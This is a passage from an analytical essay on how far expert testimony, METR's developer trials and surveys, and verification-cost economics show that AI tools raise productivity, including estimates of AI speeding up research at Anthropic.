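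The inference fails because the effort of checking has to be weighed against the benefit. Transcription is a good example, partly because the evidence comes from people who don't much like AI. Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer and author of a critical book on the subject, warns that automatic transcripts need a lot of editing, but says in *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (2026) that they still reduce the work substantially. Brandon used machine transcription for a set of conference videos. He had to check every transcript and correct many mistakes, such as "DougDB" for the database DuckDB, but the work took about 20 minutes per video, compared with about 60 three years earlier, when the software was worse.

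Sometimes the check is immediate. Simian Words' *The generation vs verification delta explains why LLM's are useful* gives the example of a word on the tip of the tongue. The writer described the word to ChatGPT and instantly recognised its suggestion, "confers", as the right one. Similarly, a business owner can judge whether a logo looks good without knowing how it was made.

The post then extends this to "anything the LLM helps me with", which goes too far. Its argument requires the user to have some intuition about whether an answer is correct, and a patient reading about cancer treatment may have none. The post partly concedes this by listing data engineering as a field where models do well but checking is hard.

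Still, many everyday requests are more like the forgotten word than the cancer treatment. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* notes that more than half of Americans use AI chatbots at least weekly. Most of them can't be working line by line, as Ptacek does. Their continued use is some evidence that they benefit, though people would also keep using a tool whose mistakes they never noticed.

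### Those who still deny it

Some people still question whether AI is useful at all. When Marcus granted that AI is valuable in coding, a reader who had been a developer for more than 30 years objected that no study free of AI companies' funding had shown it. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* quotes Zitron, a commentator, as saying in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". That was two months after what Willison calls the inflection point in coding.

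On the earlier numbers, someone who gives AI a 5% chance of being useful to experts should raise that to about 14% after one favourable report. But Luu has seen many sceptics dismiss everyone who says AI isn't fake as a self-interested liar. Someone who believes that will expect praise whether or not AI works, so the likelihood ratio is 1 again. The old question is most open for these sceptics, but testimony can't settle it for them.

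Other sceptics are making a different argument. Bjarnason calls transcription "pretty much the only useful thing" to come out of the technology, but he thinks the harms to education, workers and security comprehensively outweigh it. Zitron's main complaint in Where's Your Ed At's *AI Doesn't Have ROI* is that businesses get no return on what they spend. He argues that workers on subscriptions never learned what each piece of work cost, and a programmer who never sees the bill can't rebut that by praising the tool. Cheaper checking would help with some of these objections, particularly the one about return on spending, but it wouldn't satisfy Bjarnason.

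### Reports that describe the check

An expert's report can still bear on the new question if it explains how the expert checked the output. In *The Verification Problem*, Brown describes having two coding agents rebuild part of a product. Every automated test passed, but Brown then went through the product by hand and found that a new customer without a subscription couldn't sign up. Relying on the tests would have cost the business money. A shop owner who knew no programming could have found this fault by trying to sign up as a customer. The data leaks in Iaso's examples are different, because an owner has to know that such a fault is possible before looking for it.

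Willison quotes a similarly useful account from outside programming, by the historian Mark Humphries. GPT-6.2 Astra took 22 minutes to propose who had made an anonymous sketchbook from 1808, now in a library at Yale. It named the vicomte de Chabot and suggested that a journal of his travels, available only by order from Cleveland State University, might confirm this, which it did. The account tells readers more than "AI is great for history" would, because it shows that a historical attribution can sometimes be tested fairly easily. It doesn't show how often a model sends historians to an archive for nothing.

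Reports would be more useful still if they counted failures. An expert who checks 200 answers and finds three serious mistakes shows others roughly what they risk by not checking that kind of answer. Ptacek's story of the programmer with 13 agents includes a rough count. Someone who couldn't tell good changes from bad and merged all 13 would have accepted eight that the programmer thought weren't ready.

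## How far experts' reports of their own gains can be trusted

The argument from experts assumes that skilled people are usually right about what helps them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, knows of only one study, its own, that measured AI's effect on a group of people and also asked them to estimate it. The participants' estimates were badly wrong.

### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers had contributed for an average of five years to their projects, which were popular and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They were as well qualified as anyone to tell good code from bad in those projects.

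Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each job. Setting the list in advance matters because AI can produce longer code, or lead people to split one job into several, without getting more done. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, and would have recorded both as progress.

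The time for each job included any corrections the programmer made after another developer reviewed the work. So the trial's measurements included much of the time spent checking and repairing AI's code, though not the reviewer's.

A job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The programmers had forecast 76 minutes, and after working under both conditions they believed it had taken 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, with both groups forecasting a little over 60 minutes.

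The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed these programmers only slightly. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, their belief that AI had saved them 20% of their time was wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

The 19% figure is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, which more than half of them had never used before. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might well speed up the same people on the same work. The finding that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own work should hold for longer, because it depends less on the model. They had an unusually good basis for comparison and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Someone who uses AI every day and never works without it has less to compare against.

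The programmers misjudged how long their jobs would have taken without AI, rather than how long they did take. Becker and colleagues relied on the programmers' own records of the time each job took, and used screen recordings to check that the programmers followed the rules. But nobody can observe how long a job already done with AI would have taken without it. Many of the most impressive claims about AI depend on a guess of this kind, including Aaronson's claim that he and Witteveen would have needed a week or two without GPT-5.

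### The follow-up, and who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The results were:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
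| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither rules out that AI had no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up, and by more than the figures show.

A growing number of developers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks from the study to avoid doing them by hand. One said they avoided jobs that would take AI two hours and a person twenty.

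Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to 95 minutes each and the other two to 20. The total falls from 1,000 minutes to 800, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the researchers see only the other eight and measure a saving of 5%. If an enthusiast refuses to join the trial, the researchers see none of that person's tasks.

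Some developers also left jobs unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If they tended to abandon the slowest jobs, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. People who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how much time a task had taken, which could bias the result in either direction.

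METR's reasoning has a gap, though. Developers held back the tasks on which they *expected* AI to help most, but the first trial had shown how poor such expectations could be. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, holding those tasks back wouldn't have biased the result.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to examine whether developers' forecasts predicted where AI would help most. TFD estimates a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. The forecasts therefore seem to have had some predictive value, although TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger.

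TFD then applied a deliberately generous correction, which assumes that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This raises the overall speedup from 6% to about 20%. That is far below the doubling that many programmers report, but it can't rule out a doubling, because developers kept out of the data the kind of task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without.

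### What the refusals are worth

METR offered $50 an hour for work that the developers had chosen themselves. Those who turned it down gave up money, which makes their refusal more convincing than a survey answer. They would have given up more in the first trial, which paid $150 an hour, and METR thinks the lower rate explains some of the refusals.

The refusals are good evidence that these developers want to work with AI, but much weaker evidence of how much more they get done with it. One developer compared doing too much the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People take an Uber because it's faster, but also because they're tired or it's raining. Similarly, a developer may want AI because it removes the dullest part of the job. That benefits the developer even if the job takes just as long, but it wouldn't give an employer any more software.

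Programmers may also refuse to work without AI because they wrongly believe it speeds them up. Those in the first trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but it slowed them down. Someone with that expectation could sensibly have refused to give it up. This mistake is less likely to explain the later refusals, because the measured effects had by then turned in AI's favour.

### Speed and value

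METR next surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and published the results in May 2026. It asked them about speed and value separately. For speed, they estimated how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. For value, they estimated how much more their work was worth with AI to themselves, their team or its leaders. One value question was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

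The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

These answers can both be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on an analysis and 10 on the dashboard. Without AI, the analysis would have taken 40 hours and the dashboard 80, for a total of 120, so the researcher is working three times as fast.

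But without AI the researcher would have spent the whole week on the analysis and never built the dashboard. If the analysis is worth 100 and the dashboard 20, AI has raised the value of the week's work from 100 to 120, a factor of 1.2. The researcher who reports working "three times as fast" is telling the truth, but a manager who expects three times as much useful research will be disappointed.

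The gain in value can also exceed the gain in speed. If AI lets a researcher do valuable work they could not have done without it, comparing hours will miss that gain. METR expects the speed gain to be larger in most cases, and considers value the better measure but harder for people to estimate. Two of its questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but to METR's surprise they didn't.

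There are several other reasons to be cautious about METR's survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the respondents regularly used the coding agent Claude Code. The survey also relied on memory and prediction. The median estimates of the gain in value were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. In March 2025, METR's trial was under way and AI was slowing its participants down. That contrast isn't reassuring, although the two results don't contradict each other, because the trial's participants were a different and narrower group.

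METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more accurate, because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been. Or they may have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. But if knowing about one experiment can change people's answers, those answers depend on what people have read about AI as well as on what it does for them.

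METR then examined the seven people who claimed a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. In two more, it doubted that agents could do what the respondents described. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or output more than in value. It had too little information about the last two. METR could not confirm any of the seven claims, though it still regards the survey's averages as plausible.

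The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR treats this as weak evidence because nobody had to pay and the salaries were estimates from a Claude model. Some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. Even an honest offer would be hard to interpret, because when an employee gets more done, most of the benefit goes to the employer.

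### Twelve times faster, or twice?

Staff at AI companies use the strongest models before anyone else and know a lot about how they work. If expertise made people good judges of their own productivity, their reports would be among the best available. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small number of respondents, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the survey. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

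METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, as well as interviewing about fifteen staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

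The main published measurement is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain.

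Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence, and explains why the two figures measure different things. An experiment may now take only an afternoon to set up, but it can still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

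The gap between 12 and 2 does not by itself show that the staff were exaggerating. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argues that doubling the overall pace would require speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

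1. A model's capabilities depend on better algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power).
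3. If computing power for experiments is unchanged, labour must therefore rise by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
4. The easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speedup is close to the twelvefold speedup that the staff reported. She finds the match surprisingly good, but it supports the staff's figure less than it seems to. Her estimate depends heavily on the assumed formula, and she calls it very uncertain. It also covers everything researchers do, including reading, thinking and talking to each other. Staff voting with an emoji may well have been thinking of the tasks on which they use AI most, and METR's survey suggests that people report much larger gains in speed than in value. Still, it is a mistake to dismiss the staff's figure because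 the company is only going twice as fast.

Discounting insiders too heavily can also mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people, because insiders had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The insiders were right that progress was speeding up, but their emoji could not establish by how much.

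A company may also describe its gains cautiously. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. In August, by Brinsa's account, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

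Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but for much of the rest they have to trust METR. This is again an argument from experts, though from more credible ones. METR took no payment for the work and had sole control over its conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. These are good reasons to trust METR's honesty, but they don't show that it interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

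Another limit of the assessment, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the result extends to messier work. A doubling on tasks with clear answers is compatible with much slower progress on work whose quality takes a long time to judge.

### Pixton's notes

The mathematician Aaron Pixton's two short notes on using language models, from August 2025 and August 2026, are more informative than most testimonials, although he has no trial or internal data.

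In the first, Pixton found the models helpful for writing code to test examples, searching for papers and formatting mathematical documents. He found them unhelpful for proving things, reading papers and learning mathematics. He attributed the difference to how easily he could verify the output. He can see at once whether a diagram looks right, but he has to read every line of a model's proof with suspicion. A human author's proof usually has only a few places where an error is likely.

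One of Pixton's examples is a proof that treated odd and even values of a whole number n separately. In the even case, the model wrote "Since n/2 is odd", which is true when n is 6 but false when n is 8, so the proof silently left out every multiple of four. Pixton also saw mathematicians post AI proofs that impressed them and then turned out to be wrong. He suspected that most people are worse at checking such proofs than they think. Programmers in the first METR trial misjudged their speed, but Pixton describes a more serious problem, because an expert who misjudges a proof may report a success that never happened.

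A year later, Pixton used the models fairly often but did not think they were speeding up his research by more than about 15%. Readers can examine his reason, which is that the models save him time on coding and searching the literature, but those tasks never took up much of his working life. His progress is limited by his own understanding of the mathematics, which mostly comes from hours spent thinking about it.

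If coding, searching and formatting took 13% of a mathematician's time, a model that did them all instantly would still leave 87% of the work. The mathematician could then get through at most about 15% more in the same time (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15). A commenter on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that even infinitely fast coding can only double a programmer's output if half the work is something other than coding and can't be skipped.

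Pixton's second note also describes a use that had improved, which he calls sanity checking. He writes down a statement he doesn't fully understand and asks whether it has an obvious flaw, a simple counterexample or a standard proof. Writing the question carefully takes time, and a serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask just before a break. But he can tell at a glance whether the model has found something. Often writing the question clears up his confusion, and he never needs to send it.

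But if the model replies that the statement is true and needs a long proof, Pixton is left to check the model's work, when he had wanted it to check his. He may not bother, particularly if the question was minor. He did once check a four-step proof from the model. The first step contained a small observation that was new to him, but the other three rested on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, gave up and found a better argument himself. He thinks he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

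This account includes a success, a failure, the time the failure took and a lesson about when to stop reading. Someone who wanted to promote AI could have truthfully reported only that it found something a professional mathematician had missed, and someone who wanted to criticize it could have truthfully reported only that it wasted several days of his time.

Pixton's 15% is still a guess about how his year would have gone without AI, the kind of guess that the programmers in METR's trial got wrong. He also warns that mathematicians differ greatly. Many of his own problems ask for "a good formula" or "a nice description" of something, and he thinks these are harder for models than a request to prove or disprove a statement. Dynomight's estimate of 50% may be just as accurate for a person who works differently. Other mathematicians can use the details of Pixton's notes, rather than his figure,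 by asking how much of their own time they spend on the tasks that he says AI can do.

### Which claims a self-report can carry

Experts are well placed to report what happened, because they don't have to imagine what would have happened without AI. Aaronson could see that GPT-5 had suggested a function that worked, and Brandon knew how long he had spent correcting each machine transcript.

Reports are also reasonably good evidence of change over time when the same person uses the same standard. Pixton's notes became more favourable between 2025 and 2026, and he named 2026 as the year when some conversations with models began to improve his understanding on balance. Respondents to METR's survey thought their gains had grown, and the ten returning developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speedup. This evidence consistently suggests improvement but doesn't establish how much.

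A claim like "AI makes me three times as productive" is much weaker because it combines a guess about how long the work would have taken, a choice of which tasks to count and a judgement of what the extra work is worth. An error in any of these can account for most of the claimed gain. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity what a team's extra output is worth, since their answers may be better grounded. Even good answers from every employee would not be enough to support a claim about a whole company, because people who work faster may still have to wait for the same computers.

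Experts could make their own claims much easier to believe by using METR's method. A programmer can list the next few dozen tasks, toss a coin to decide for each one whether to use AI, and record how long they take. One person's results would be too noisy to detect a gain of 10% or 20%, which METR struggled to measure with 57 developers, but a tenfold gain should be obvious after about a dozen tasks.

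## What checking costs, and who gains when it is cheap

### A break-even rule

Whether AI saves time on a task depends on how long the task takes by hand (d), how long it takes to get an answer from the model (g), how long it takes to check that answer (c) and how often the answer is right (p). A careful user spends g + c on every task, plus a further d when the answer is wrong, which happens in a fraction 1 − p of cases. The average total is g + c + (1 − p) × d. AI saves time when this total is less than d, which is the case when g + c is less than p × d.

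**Break-even rule:** AI saves time when g + c < p × d.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, or five minutes of prompting with a model that is right half the time. Redoing the task by hand when the model is wrong adds 30 minutes on average. If checking takes 10 minutes, the average time is 5 + 10 + 30 = 45 minutes, and AI saves 15 minutes. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average time is 65 minutes, and AI adds 5 minutes. The break-even point is a 25-minute check. Two experts could therefore get right answers from the same model equally often and honestly report opposite experiences, because one expert's work is quicker to check.

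A better model saves time, but checking limits how much. With the 30-minute check, a model that is right 90% of the time cuts the average total time from 65 minutes to 41. A perfect model would cut it to 35, and 30 of those minutes would be spent checking correct answers. The user could stop checking only after learning that the model was perfect.

An agent can also try again instead of handing the task back. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, the task takes 1/p attempts on average, with a total time of (g + c)/p. In the first example that is 30 minutes rather than 45. The gain is much larger when a computer does the checking. If each round takes half a minute of the user's time, a model that is right only once in fifty attempts still finishes an hour's work using 25 minutes of the user's time on average. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a model that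 has failed at a task ten times will probably fail again.

The rule also treats the check as perfect, which it rarely is. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, including some judgements with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct judgements. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right.

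### People who cannot check

Someone who can't judge an answer acts on it unchecked, so the value of AI to them depends on the damage a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 to this person and a wrong one loses them 300. If the model is right 90% of the time, the expected result is 90 − 30 = +60. If it is right 70% of the time, the result is 70 − 90 = −20. They break even at 75%. A better model can therefore make AI worth using for people who never check anything, even if checking gets no easier. This limits the claim that verification now decides what AI is worth.

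The more harm a wrong answer would do, the more often the model must be right to be worth using. If a wrong answer does 10 units of harm, as a bad logo idea might, the model needs to be right only about 9% of the time. If it does 10,000 units, the model has to be right more than 99% of the time. These calculations assume that the alternative to using AI is doing nothing. A patient who could see a doctor should compare the model with the doctor, while a patient who can't reach one may sensibly accept a worse model.

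This user's main difficulty is finding p. They can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so they can't count them. The figure has to come from experts who ask the sort of questions other people ask and count the failures.

Even a poor check can be worth having. Suppose a checker with the same rates as the *EduPanel* experts reviews 100 answers from the model that is right 70% of the time. If every answer the checker objects to is discarded, 63 right answers and about 17 wrong ones remain. The expected result per answer rises from −20 to about +13, before subtracting the checker's pay.

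People who are able to check may still decide not to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. With the paper's standard settings, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker values a success at 8, a failure at −6 and, in one case the settings allow, the effort of doing the task by hand at −2.5. Working by hand is then worth 2.0 to the worker, and delegating without a check is worth 3.1. The employer values a success at 14 and a failure at −12, and bears only part of the burden of the effort. When the worker delegates without a check instead of working by hand, the task's value to the employer falls from about 6.8 to 4.9.

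If the same worker is good at spotting errors, delegating and checking is worthwhile, and the employer's value rises to about 8.5. Everyone in the model understands what AI can do, and the worker who is bad at checking skips it because the burden outweighs the benefit to that worker, not out of laziness. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer because it leads them to stop checking.

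That fits what happens in hospitals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to corroborate, so they check least where they are least likely to spot an error unaided.

### Why checking might stay expensive

The economists on whom Frey draws have turned the scarcity of checkers into a theory of the whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify it is:

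cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the checker's wage over the whole delay as a cost of checking, because the person who approved the work remains answerable for it throughout. That seems too high when the checker can do other work while waiting, but it explains why nobody will cheaply guarantee a ten-year business strategy.

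Firms can safely automate a task if the AI costs less than a person and checking its work costs less than someone is willing to pay. The "verifiable share" is the fraction of tasks that meet both conditions. If AI is cheaper than people on six of ten equal-sized tasks, and checking is affordable on four of those six, the verifiable share is 40%. If more computing power then makes AI cheaper on nine tasks, but checking is affordable on only one of the three new ones, the verifiable share rises to 50%, while the number of tasks that firms are tempted to automate without a check doubles from two to four.

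Experience makes a checker faster but also raises the checker's wage. A junior reviewer on $50 an hour who needs eight hours to check a document costs $400. A specialist with four times the experience needs two hours, which costs $300 at $150 an hour but $600 at $300 an hour. A firm that will pay at most $500 for the check can't afford the specialist at the higher rate. Catalini and colleagues call this rise in cost "verification cost disease", and it occurs whenever experts' pay rises faster than their speed.

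The formula leaves out that experts also find mistakes juniors would miss however long they took. The $400 check may therefore be no substitute for the specialist's $600 one, which would make the shortage of experts worse than the formula implies.

Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage of competent checkers to grow, because people learn to check work by first doing it, and AI is taking over the entry-level jobs where they would have learned. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That figure measures only employment, and it will take years to see whether the fall leads to fewer competent checkers.

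The theory is too pessimistic about work that nobody checks. Under the theory, unverified AI labour adds nothing to productive capacity, however often it is right. But in the earlier example, the person who never checked anything still gained 60 on average with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

### Does checking have to take human time?

The theory also assumes that human time will keep limiting checking, which is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes automatic, as when a program has to pass a test, so what they still call verification is the part that needs people. How large that part is remains an open question.

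They agree that the cost of checking is small in some fields. AI can safely look for mathematical proofs or predict how proteins fold, they write, because we can verify the answer without understanding how the machine reached it. Elsewhere they expect firms to use one AI to check another, and in their model the price of doing so falls towards zero as computing power grows. They object that the two systems will share blind spots. In *Seeing real value from AI*, an article from the MIT business school, Murray reports Catalini's view that this creates a false sense of confidence.

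How serious this is depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time. If a second model checks the answers and misses one error in ten, whatever the error, 1% of all answers will be wrong and still get through. If it shares most of the first model's blind spots and misses eight errors in ten, 8% will. The user will see the same tick in both cases. Catalini and colleagues include a penalty for shared errors and assume that it is large, but they don't estimate it. The penalty also doesn't apply to every automatic check. Lean's kernel, for example, follows fixed rules, so it shouldn't accept a faulty proof just because a language model would.

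*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a paper on how firms combine AI services, suggests a good way to divide the remaining cases. Some checks are hard only because nobody has invested in tools for them, and these should get easier as the tools improve. Looking up whether the cases in a legal brief exist is one example. Other checks are hard because they require waiting for events or exercising professional judgement. For instance, a doctor can't use software to find out by next week what Wei's diet of bison and broccoli does to people over ten years.

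### What happens if checking gets cheap

In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham says he thinks tools will take over much more of the checking. He predicts that documents will come with a machine-checked list confirming, for instance, that the factual claims are accurate and the argument is consistent. A tax return could come with a check against each of the tax authority's rules, and a legal memo with a check of its citations. Programmers already ask models to write tests along with a program, and he expects this practice to spread.

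If AI makes a paper's quality easier to check, credentials should matter less. The researcher Ryan Briggs predicts the opposite, that readers flooded with competent-looking papers will fall back on the author's reputation. Cunningham replies that AI has two opposing effects. Readers want to know how good a paper is, but they see a mixture of quality and polish. That mixture used to be informative because people who did careful work usually wrote it up carefully too. AI makes polish easy for everyone, so the mixture becomes less informative and readers rely more on reputation. But AI can also make quality itself easier to observe, which reduces that reliance. Cunningham suspects that models may be relatively better as referees than as authors, in which case the second effect would be larger.

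The argument from experts depends on credentials in the same way. We ask what Knuth or Gowers thinks of AI because we can't easily judge its mathematics ourselves. The better we can check its output directly, the less we have to rely on their reputations, though we may still want their opinion on whether a result is interesting.

Cunningham also sketches, in what he calls a very hasty model, why making ideas easier to produce and making them easier to check are worth more together. Someone has n ideas of unknown value and can learn the true value of any one of them at a cost c. The best strategy is to keep checking until an idea beats a threshold σ, and to settle for the best one if none does. At the threshold, the average improvement from one more check equals its cost.

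If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average improvement over σ is (1 − σ)²/2, so σ = 1 − √(2c). Cunningham's formula for the expected result then becomes σ − σⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which gives:

| Cost of a check | Stop at an idea worth | Result with 1 idea | Result with 10 ideas | Gain from 9 more ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

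The nine extra ideas are worth about four times as much when checking is easy. When checking is hard, the searcher takes the first idea worth more than 0.4 and usually never looks at the others. Making checking easier also helps people with more ideas more, adding 0.16 for someone with one idea and 0.39 for someone with ten. A machine that produces hundreds of ideas therefore makes a good checker more valuable. For example, it makes Lean, which checks proofs, more valuable to mathematicians than it was when proofs were scarce.

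*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, finds that when checking an idea costs far more than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many ideas one can check. For example, a laboratory with a budget of 1,000 can generate and check ten ideas if each costs 1 to generate and 99 to check. It could still check only ten if generating ideas were free, but nearly twenty if the cost of each check halved.

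Cunningham's model also rests on generous assumptions. In it, a check always reveals the truth and the ideas are independent, but ten suggestions from one language model may be ten versions of the same suggestion. He also accepts that reputation will matter more for claims that must be checked against the world and are hard to establish. These are largely the claims with a long feedback delay in Catalini and colleagues' formula. The two sides disagree mainly about the large middle ground of memos, reports and research papers, which a language model can check, though nobody has established how many errors it would share with the author.

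### Who should gain most

Experiments can test what each theory implies about whether AI helps novices or experts more. In the example below, a novice accepts every answer, while an expert catches 80% of the wrong ones and discards them without loss. As before, a right answer is worth 100. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the novice's expected result, then the expert's.

| | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
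|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer costs 300 | 80 and 92 | −20 and 52 |
| A wrong answer costs 10 | 94.5 and 94.9 | 67 and 69.4 |

The expert's advantage in each cell is the AI's error rate, times the loss from an error, times the share of errors the expert catches. If any of the three is close to zero, the novice does almost as well as the expert, and has gained more from AI because they started from a lower level. The ability to check is very valuable when all three are substantial.

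In the customer-support study that Frey cites, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents at a company introducing an AI assistant. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. (Frey's 14% is from an earlier version of the customer-support study.) Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the effects on the most experienced were small.

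Frey notes that the assistant could spread good practices because it was trained on the conversations of successful agents. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that agents who had used the assistant were still faster during outages than before they started using it, which suggests that they had learned something. A bad suggestion in a support chat also does fairly little harm, since the customer will usually say that it didn't help. But the assistant dates from before ChatGPT, and the study offers little evidence about what current models do for people in harder jobs.

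An experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, using GPT-4, is more revealing because the same kind of worker did two kinds of task. On tasks the model could do well, consultants whose initial performance was in the lower half improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%. On a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. The workers were highly educated in both cases, but the model's error rate differed.

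Findings on which software developers gain more from AI conflict, even though programmers have unusually good ways of checking their work. Cruces and colleagues describe three field experiments with 4,867 developers in which the less experienced gained more, and a study of data from more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The experiments counted completed tasks, but a beginner can complete a task with code that someone else later has to repair.

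### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

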